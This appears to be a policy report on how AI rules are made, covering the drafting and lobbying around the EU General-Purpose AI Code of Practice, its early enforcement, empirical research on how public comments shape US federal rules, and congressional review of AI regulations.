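Anyone could read the drafts, but only participants and observers could comment on them, and they had to join by 25 August 2024, less than four weeks after the invitation. American notice and comment is more open in this respect. The deadlines for comments were also tight. The EU allowed four weeks, including Christmas, for its second draft, which was shorter than even the 30 days the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave the public for its reporting proposal.

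The first draft drew 354 written submissions, and the experts published the next version three weeks after the deadline. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they admitted that they had mostly added detail and clarified the text, and that they might not yet have got to the passages that hadn't changed. But after many of the commitments they also added boxes explaining what they had changed and often which kind of participant had asked for it, though they apparently had no legal duty to do so. Readers can use the boxes to follow some of the arguments from draft to draft.

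### Which risks count as systemic?

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The experts asked participants which criteria to use in deciding what goes on the list, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

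In the second draft, the drafters folded automated AI research into a broader risk called "loss of human oversight", which left five risks on the compulsory list. They put abuse material and intimate images on a new, second list, along with privacy, surveillance and major accidents. Companies had to consider the risks on this list only when looking for further systemic risks. By the third draft, the drafters had also taken discrimination off the compulsory list.

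Human rights and civil society groups called this a downgrading of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the experts replied that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer can't know about, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for uses that violate people's rights.

That is a fair answer for a badly designed recruitment tool, but it's less convincing for a bias the model learned in training. The experts' own second draft had warned that such a model could pass discriminatory patterns on to "many downstream systems". In that case, only the developer can fix the problem at its source.

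The final text is a compromise. Its fixed list has four risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but developers must also draw up a list of other risks that could be systemic, using set factors such as whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities. The risks that critics wanted on the fixed list were left to this procedure, so whether they are addressed depends largely on how honestly each company follows it.

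A company that ignored fundamental rights would still be taking a legal risk, because the Act's own definition of systemic risk mentions them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address.

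### Who tests a model before release?

The first draft would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing", by the AI Office or a private evaluator, before they released a model with systemic risk. They would also have sent the AI Office their safety reports before release.

In their responses, developers wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary or at least limited. They argued there were too few qualified evaluators and that a requirement could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory testing before every release.

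In the second draft, the experts moved closer to the developers' position. A company would need an outside assessor only if it couldn't show that the model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. The experts pointed out that the results would be due only on release, and that companies could reject an assessor's recommendations as long as they recorded the disagreement. This largely addressed the fear of pre-approval, since officials could no longer count on seeing a safety report before a model's release.

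The experts reversed direction in the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, thought the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft and that protection for whistleblowers seemed weaker. But it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment. Technology industry groups still called the assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

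The final code requires independent outside evaluators, and the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one, or if it tried to find qualified evaluators and failed. The second exception could become a large loophole if evaluators remain scarce, although it should matter less as more start operating. Neither side got what it had asked for, but the developers lost on their main demand, that outside assessment be voluntary, two months before California legislators dropped audits from SB 53.

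### Details that came back later

The experts also changed how specific the code was about companies' internal organisation. In the first draft, they asked for someone at executive and board level to be responsible for systemic risk. The second draft had "key performance indicators" that outsiders could check fairly easily, including whether a larger company had appointed a chief risk officer or an equivalent and whether it had an internal audit team reporting to the board.

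The experts dropped the performance indicators from the third draft. The final code asks companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. It was evidently hard to tell what this required in practice. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the passage, with a detailed checklist for companies. The checklist came out more than a year after the end of the public process in which participants had debated the earlier indicators.

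### Did the companies get special access?

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, accused technology companies of using "structural advantages" to weaken the code. They based their report on interviews and lobbying papers, according to Euronews (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

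The European Commission has always been open about the fact that model developers attended their own workshops with the experts in each round, in addition to the meetings open to all participants. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies this by calling the developers the "main addressees" of the code. Other participants could speak, ask questions and answer polls in working groups drawn from about 1,000 people.

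The Commission's other defence is openness. In its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), it promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with every participant. In March 2025, when the experts had already written three drafts, they also planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

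There are good reasons to talk to developers separately. They know which tests are practical, and a voluntary code is useless if none of them signs it. But they can threaten not to sign, which gives them leverage that no human rights group has.

The last stage of the process is harder to defend. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the experts published nothing more until the final text on 10 July. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Anyone could compare the drafts published up to March, but outsiders have no drafts to compare from the final three months, when the experts settled the wording that now counts. The last talks on New York's RAISE Act were similarly closed.

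*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry shaped the code "to a significant extent", but it cites Nemitz and Oueslati, so it isn't fully independent confirmation of their account. A better study of whether industry's access changed the code would compare the written submissions with the drafts that followed them. Researchers may struggle to get those submissions. One person had to file a formal request on the website AsktheEU for the consultation submissions on systemic risk.

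There is strong evidence that developers had privileged access, but much weaker evidence that this access decided the outcome. In the drafts, the experts gave developers much of what they wanted on the timing of safety reports, but not on outside evaluators. Some of the experts' retreats may also have had other causes. For example, performance indicators that fit a company with thousands of staff may not fit a start-up.

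### Parliament and the Ombudsman

The European Parliament had no vote on the code. The experts briefed a working group of its members in December 2024. In March 2025, several members who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission about the third draft. They argued that the code could not make assessing risks to fundamental rights optional, because legislators had made it compulsory. The experts added the procedure for identifying further risks after this protest, but human rights groups had made the same complaint, so it's impossible to tell whose objection mattered more.

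The two campaign groups also went to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but whose findings aren't binding. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that their June 2025 complaint alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting. The groups said the Commission hadn't responded to their earlier criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The final code came out five weeks after the complaint, so even a quick finding could hardly have changed the text.

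In November 2025 she found maladministration in the Commission's handling of several urgent proposals for other laws, including an "omnibus" (a package of amendments to existing laws) that loosened companies' sustainability duties. The Commission had skipped steps that its own guidelines call for, such as a full public consultation.

That same month, the Commission proposed a digital omnibus that would amend the AI Act. Changing the Act requires the approval of Parliament and the member states, so legislators had a vote, which they had lacked on the code. The resulting amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still began on time.

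Legislators also added a ban that the Commission hadn't proposed. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into such images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The experts had left this subject on the code's optional list, whereas legislators could change the law to ban such systems.

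### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 28 organisations that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but no leading Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

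Meta refused to sign the code but later signed the White House Accord, so it does not object to voluntary commitments as such. It probably objects to the code because a European regulator can use the code to judge whether a company is obeying the law. Meta's refusal is also evidence against the idea that industry wrote the code, though a company might refuse to sign even a weak code if it hoped for a weaker one.

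### The first four months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. For models on sale before August 2025, it cannot use these powers until August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

At the same time, outsiders gained new ways to reach the AI Office. Anyone can send it a complaint, and whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model have separate channels. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

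The first test, the Hugging Face breach in July, came before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups had written to the Commission's president asking for penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

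In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, and the AI Office can follow up by evaluating the model.

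By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. American legislators and campaigners have been asking much the same questions, but the Commission has legal powers to follow them up. The answers aren't public, so outsiders still can't judge them.

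Enforcement could also provoke US retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price". Officials who expect retaliation may prefer to keep requesting information, the only step they are publicly known to have taken against frontier developers so far.

Three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to have the Commission follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

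## What studies find about the influence of public comments

The experts behind the EU's code and the California report changed their drafts after people commented, but outsiders usually can't tell whose comments mattered. Researchers have the same trouble with ordinary US federal rules, though they have far more cases to compare and have recently begun using language models to read millions of comments. Most of the rules they study have nothing to do with AI, but a rule on frontier models would go through the same procedure unless the agency used an exception.

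### Who gets what they ask for

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence was greater when business submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of a bias towards business.

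Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors conducted a much larger study, *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*. They analysed over 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, and identified more than 6,000 organisations that had lobbied on the rules. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and were more successful at changing the rules' content. They can pay for better lawyers and data, but they may also be better at choosing to lobby where they are likely to succeed.

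Companies can make their views look more widely shared than they are. Officials tend to treat a nonprofit's comment as an independent check on what a company tells them. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018), in *Hall of Mirrors*, tested that assumption by linking comments on federal rules to grants from corporate foundations. A nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had recently given it at least $5,000, according to the University of Chicago's business school. Their comments also tended to use similar language.

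When a company's grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments. The researchers conclude that companies use grants strategically. Some companies surely just give money to groups that already agree with them, though the 76 percent figure held up when the researchers controlled for shared interests. The finding about final rules is weaker because it concerns how an agency discusses a rule, and an agency can describe a company's argument at length and then reject it.

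### A change is not proof of influence

Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents within 3 days. Companies ask for 15 days, and the final rule gives them 7. A researcher who measures how far the rule moved towards the companies' position would find that they got 4 of the 12 extra days they wanted. That doesn't show whether their comments had any effect, because officials might have chosen 7 days without them.

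| What happened inside the agency | Deadline without the companies' comments | Effect of the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Officials wanted 3 days until the companies persuaded them that it was too short | 3 days | 4 extra days |
| Officials ran their own trial and learned that an investigation takes a week | 7 days | None |
| Officials always wanted 7 days and proposed 3 so that they could give way | 7 days | None |

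The public record could look identical in all three cases. Officials might write each time that they had extended the deadline in response to comments, since saying so would have no downside for them and would please the commenters. The last case is plausible. *Feasibility and Feedback*, a conference paper from April 2026, models agencies as choosing strategically both what to propose and how long to take comments.

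The same measurement can miss influence altogether. If the companies had persuaded officials privately before the proposal came out, both the proposal and the final rule would have specified 7 days, and a study of comments would have recorded no change.

There is good evidence that much of the contact happens early. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollution from before the proposal until after the final rule, according to the legal review site Jotwell. Before proposals came out, industry had on average 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, reports the figure in *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, which disputes the conclusions Senator Elizabeth Warren drew from it. Some of those contacts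 were probably EPA staff asking factories for data, and contact isn't the same as influence. But a ratio that large means public interest groups were almost absent when officials were writing the first draft.

Lobbying can also change a rule at the White House, where the budget office reviews important rules. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying during it was associated with changes to the text. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A researcher who compares only the proposal and the final rule could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the public comments.

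### Matching comments to the text of rules

A rule can contain hundreds of duties, and most commenters care about only a few. Until recently, researchers had to read rules and comments by hand or judge each rule as a whole, but language models now let them track individual sentences.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. They used language models to split the rules into provisions, extract commenters' claims and match the claims to the provisions. When an agency modified a provision, it adopted the wording of 11 percent of the matched comments and responded to the substance of another 12 percent in its own words. For provisions the agency added, the figures were 26 and 32 percent.

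These percentages leave out provisions that agencies kept or deleted, so they don't measure a commenter's odds of success. Among the proposed provisions that the researchers traced to a final rule, agencies kept about 49 percent unchanged, deleted 43 percent and modified 8 percent.

Borrowed wording is still better evidence of influence than a rule that only moves in the direction a commenter wanted, because officials who had already planned a concession would have less reason to write it in the commenter's words. People who checked a sample of the borrowed wording by hand confirmed 80 percent of the cases.

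The agencies' published replies were also a fairly accurate guide to which comments affected the rules. When an agency wrote that it agreed with a comment, the comment's wording appeared in the rule 74 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent when it disagreed. If an agency has to publish replies, people can therefore learn a lot from them about how comments changed a rule.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, are more sceptical that comments influence rules. They matched about 70,000 comments to 12,243 proposed duties in 29 EPA rulemakings. The agency revised 69 percent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest, but part of this gap seems to arise because controversial rules change more overall. Within a single rulemaking, having five or more commenters raised a duty's odds of revision by an estimated 54 percent, with a margin of error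 from a slight reduction to almost a tripling. Duties that drew opposition were no more likely to change than duties that drew support.

Commenters had addressed fewer than 6 percent of the duties, so most revisions changed text that apparently nobody had commented on. Internal review, court deadlines and technical corrections could explain many of these revisions. The 6 percent figure is probably too low, though, because more than half of the EPA comments in the researchers' full collection consist only of an attached file, and the researchers recovered just a sample of these files. Law firms and trade associations often send their detailed objections as attachments.

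Researchers disagree on how much agencies change their proposals. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules and found that 32 percent of proposed duties survived in recognisable form. The equivalent figure in the DOCKET study is 57 percent. Fan and Yao found that EPA had dropped fewer than 2 percent of its proposed duties altogether.

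The studies disagree partly because their samples differ and results vary by agency. In Leahey's data, 57 percent of duties survived at the Treasury and only 19 percent at the Interior Department. But much of the disagreement comes from how each method decides that two sentences are the same. Leahey compares the grammatical parts of a sentence, so, as he acknowledges, a thoroughly rewritten duty counts as gone. Fan and Yao's software accepted much looser matches.

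Software can also misclassify a real change as cosmetic. Fan and Yao's program classified 58 heavily commented duties as merely reworded, but after reading the texts themselves, they put only 15 in that group. If an agency lowered a reporting threshold for AI models from 10^26 operations to 10^25, it would change only one digit in the text but bring many more models under the rule.

### What mass campaigns achieve

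Most people who comment on a federal rule do so because a group asked them to. In *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Devin Judge-Lord used software similar to plagiarism detectors to trace comments to the campaigns behind them. He found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80 percent of the 48 million comments on regulations.gov. He also found that mass campaigns are almost always an attempt to draw more people into a dispute, and seldom a way for rich groups to create an impression of public support.

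Agencies seem to give mass comment campaigns less weight than other comments. *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019) describes a study by Steven Balla and his colleagues of about 1,000 campaigns aimed at EPA rules. EPA mentioned campaigns in its replies at a lower rate than it cited other comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules.

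This is partly by design. Agencies have to consider the arguments in comments, and the ten-thousandth copy of a letter contains the same argument as the first. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* (2021) accepts that public preferences can be relevant to a rule but objects to measuring them by counting comments. That objection is sound because commenters are self-selected. A proper survey would tell officials much more about what the public wants.

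Comment campaigns may work better on Congress than on agencies. Large campaigns tend to coincide with letters from members of Congress, and coalitions with more members on their side win more often. But a controversial rule would attract both campaigners and legislators anyway, so it's hard to say how much the campaigns contribute.

### Fake people and machine-written comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received almost 22 million comments by the deadline and another three million afterwards, according to ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021). About 6 percent of the comments were unique.

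New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the public comments on the 2017 federal proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to them. One college student had sent about 7.7 million opposing it under invented names.

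The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. Spangher et al. recount that the FCC, unusually, cited individual comments in its replies, and that a researcher later traced about 1,200 links between the two.

The agency chose to answer a small number of arguments from about 25 million comments. Fraudulent comments still did harm by putting false statements in people's names and making real letters harder to find.

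In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, showed that a comment campaign could use computer-generated text instead of copied letters. He used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's request to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the request received on the federal website. People who read a mix of real and generated comments did no better than chance at telling them apart. Weiss then withdrew his comments.

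Newer models write much better, but their comments don't necessarily make the same arguments as people's. Spangher and colleagues had several models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5, comment on proposals from 558 dockets. The generated comments sounded right, but only 18 to 30 percent of their claims matched a claim made by a person. Most models' comments agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labour unions. Only 5 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's claims, and almost none argued from experience. Telling the models to write as a union or a company didn't remove the skew. These models are now several generations old, so current ones may do better.

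A person who uses AI to put a real objection into good English isn't committing fraud, and an agency that judges comments by their content can treat that comment like any other. The larger risk is that, if many people rely on the same few models, a docket could fill up with polite requests for small procedural changes, and officials might conclude that hardly anyone objected to the rule itself.

### When software reads the comments

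Spangher and colleagues report that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse comments, but that systematic evaluations of this use are lacking. The best available evidence on errors comes from researchers' own tools, which do similar work.

Tools for analyzing public comments do well on average. When people checked 50 results from each of eleven steps in the DOCKET system, they agreed with 95 percent. But the component that matched comments to rule text scored between 0.73 and 0.81 out of 1 for four agencies, including the aviation and workplace safety regulators, and below 0.1 for six others, including the Food and Drug Administration. The researchers had very few test examples for those six, and they used a stronger model to check the matches afterwards. An agency that bought a tool based on its average score might not notice such a gap.

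Software also couldn't reach or read some files, so only about 71 percent of the comments in the collection were usable after processing. In the study by Tran and colleagues, a language model found about 90 percent of the sentences that cited a source but only 65 percent of commenters' affiliations.

A missed comment matters most if it is the only one to make its point. The Supreme Court suspended EPA's ozone plan because the agency hadn't properly answered one line of objection. If software had grouped that objection with a thousand form letters, the agency could have lost the same case without anyone on its staff having read the objection. Using software to group identical letters is fairly safe, but using it to decide which objections are significant is much riskier, and staff would need to check what it sets aside.

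### What happened to comments on AI policy

In the largest recent test of public comment on AI, the White House asked in early 2025 what its AI Action Plan should include and received 10,068 responses by the March deadline. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank analysis, found that individuals sent about 93 percent of them. About 95 percent of the responses from individuals concerned copyright, with many addressing AI's effect on artists, and most were very short.

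IFP focused on 721 submissions from organisations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 605 were about gathering evidence on AI's risks and 194 were about export controls. Most of the export control recommendations favoured stronger or more effective controls. Frontier developers wrote mainly about infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad, and avoided civil rights and evidence of risks.

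The plan came out on 23 July 2025. IAPP's *AI in every home*, by an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the comments from 755 organisations:

| In the comments and the plan | Mainly the administration's own | Common in the comments, missing from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Action against "woke AI" | Copyright |
| Data centres and the power grid | Limits on funding for states with burdensome AI laws | A federal privacy law |
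| Cooperation between government, companies and researchers | A stronger emphasis on export controls and chip manufacturing | Guardrails for high-risk uses |

Matches between the comments and the plan are weak evidence of influence. President Trump had already ordered a plan to secure American dominance in AI, and officials who wanted that would probably have backed data centres without any comments. The plan's omissions are more informative. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised copyright, but the plan doesn't mention it, although the president did in his speech announcing the plan. Officials may have preferred to leave the subject to the courts. They didn't have to explain the omission, because they had issued a request for information and not a proposed rule.

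In an earlier request for comments, in 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked whether the government should act on models with openly available weights. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 comments, 74 percent of them from individuals. They compared the request with consultations in Australia and Colombia and concluded that officials in all three countries neither advertised widely nor responded to what they heard. They also complain that less than 1 percent of each population took part, but hardly any written consultation could meet that standard. It would be fairer to judge officials on whether they explained what they did with the arguments.

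Tran and colleagues examined the evidence supplied in 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, after excluding short and duplicate submissions. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies did in comments of the same length, and companies mostly cited websites. This contrasts with earlier scholars' warnings that companies could gain an advantage by overwhelming officials with technical material.

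This finding is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that industry controls what regulators know. But counting citations misses the information that only companies have. A developer may cite nothing and still tell officials more than a commenter with a long bibliography, for example by reporting what a new safeguard cost or how a model behaved in an unpublished test. The study also couldn't measure the effect of the evidence, partly because many of the dockets never led to a regulation.

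### When comments change a rule

Comments seem to have the most influence when they offer specific, usable detail. Stuart Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, studied rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording, which an agency can grant without conceding anything, succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, summarised by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations.

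Timing matters too, though the evidence is less direct. The air pollution study shows who talks to officials before a rule is proposed but doesn't measure what they gain from it. Still, officials can easily change a text they haven't settled on. For frontier AI, that stage has tended to be private, as when three developers commented on the White House's review framework before anyone else had seen it.

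A legal duty to respond to public comments leads agencies to give reasons more reliably than it leads them to change their rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

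Courts review few rules in practice. Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that they had reviewed only 8 percent of the 90 air pollution rules. The threat of a lawsuit may still make officials more careful with every rule, but that effect is hard to observe. Researchers could look for it by comparing export rules, which courts can't review for arbitrariness, with similarly technical rules from agencies without that exemption.

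A separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments found that interest groups had less influence on an agency when Congress was paying attention to it (Yackee 2006, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*). Attention from the president had no such effect.

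## What studies find about congressional oversight

Federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year, and Congress can't watch them all. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways of choosing what to look at. On a "police patrol", a committee inspects agencies on its own initiative to look for problems. With a "fire alarm", it waits for a company, union or campaign group to complain and then investigates. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected prefer alarms, which let them spend their time on problems that voters and interest groups already care about.

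Fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress relies on outsiders to report problems, depends on published rules. Because the White House did not publish its review framework, hardly anyone could object to particular terms, and the senators who wrote to officials in August 2026 had to ask what the standards were. Finding problems in an unpublished framework would require police-patrol oversight, in which Congress looks for them itself. That takes staff, security clearances and a committee chair who wants to investigate.

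An alarm also has no effect unless a legislator responds. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much less about individual legislators' decisions about whether to respond than about the procedures behind the alarms.

### The Congressional Review Act, step by step

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives legislators a fast way to act on a complaint about a rule.

1. The agency sends the rule to both chambers and to GAO. Until it does, the rule can't legally take effect.
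2. Members have about 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. If Congress adjourns for the year too soon after receiving a rule, a new window opens in the next session.
3. Both chambers vote. A simple majority is enough because senators can't filibuster the resolution, as PolicyRisk's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. Thirty senators can force it out of committee, which helps a minority party to bring it to the floor.
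4. The president signs or vetoes it. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.
5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void. The agency can't issue a "substantially similar" one unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

The main obstacle to Congress cancelling a rule is getting the president's signature. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists the cancelled rules, which shows when Congress has been able to get it.

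| Year | Rules cancelled | President who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush |
| 2017 | 15 | Trump |
| 2018 | 1 | Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump |
| 2026, to August | 1 | Trump |

All but one of these 43 rules were issued before the president who signed the cancellation took office, under a predecessor from the other party. The exception, a 2017 rule on arbitration in consumer finance, came from an agency that an Obama appointee still ran. Presidents rarely approve cancelling their own officials' rules. By December 2025 they had vetoed 17 resolutions to cancel rules, 11 of them under President Biden, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Congress cancelled only 36 of the 91,730 rules that agencies submitted between 1996 and June 2025, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Congressional Review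 Act*.

President Trump would presumably veto a resolution against his own administration's AI rules, and the Democratic majorities that take over in January fall short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The Act could matter more in 2029 if the presidency changes party, because Congress could then cancel rules from the administration's last months. That might hinder people who want better rules on frontier models, since the ban on similar rules would also bind the new president's officials.

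Congress has also begun to use the Congressional Review Act to cancel older agency actions. In April 2026 it cancelled a 2023 order on federal land in Minnesota. The GW Regulatory Studies Center noted that month that Congress was using the Act in ways few people had expected.

### Could an AI review framework be a "rule"?

The Congressional Review Act uses the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which covers many guidance documents that never go through notice and comment. Agencies often fail to send these documents to Congress. They also neglect the timetable for formal rules. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that 119 of 462 major rules from the Biden years had effective dates that didn't allow for the Act's 60-day wait.

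The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* describes how legislators can act on a rule that an agency never submitted to them. A member asks the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the document is a rule. If GAO says yes, Congress treats the printing of that opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule, and the period for a resolution begins. Senator Warren used this process for the Commerce Department's refusal to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and had GAO's opinion printed in the Record on 18 May 2026.

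Her request is the only publicly known one of its kind about AI policy. The House Science Committee (2026) asked GAO in February to survey federal and state AI laws, but that request can't start a period for Congress to vote on overturning a rule. A member of Congress could still ask GAO about the White House's review framework, because requests have no deadline (The Regulatory Review, *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026).

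The request's weakest point would be authorship, because the Act covers statements by agencies and the president isn't an agency. In the Diffusion case, GAO found that Commerce had used its own statutory powers and wasn't a "mere conduit" for the president. Officials wrote the review framework on the president's orders, however, and the only legal authority they have cited is a draft of his executive order. If Commerce issued its own version under powers Congress had given it, that version would be much easier to classify as a rule.

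The framework would meet the rest of the definition more easily because it applies to every developer with a qualifying model and governs future reviews. The administration could reply that the framework is voluntary, and that the Act exempts agency procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations. The past opinions GAO reviewed in the Diffusion case suggest that this argument would be weak.

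| Agency action | Did the Act cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve letters on how it supervises banks | Yes | They set expectations that shaped banks' internal operations |
| Press statement ending a reporting duty for some credit unions | Yes | It removed a duty and encouraged them to change how they operated |
| Draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology | No | The agency was still taking comments and planned to revise it |
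| Social Security manual on using information from the internet | No | It bound only the agency's own staff |
| Twelve-month grace period for student loan borrowers | No | Borrowers still owed the payments |

The Federal Reserve letters are the closest comparison because they told banks what supervisors expected. A framework under which developers keep a new model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days would shape developers' operations at least as much as the letters shaped banks' operations. The framework is also finished, unlike the draft guidance.

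The Act excludes rules that address one named company on its particular facts, so it wouldn't have helped Anthropic against the June export order. An agency can therefore avoid the Act by dealing with developers one at a time.

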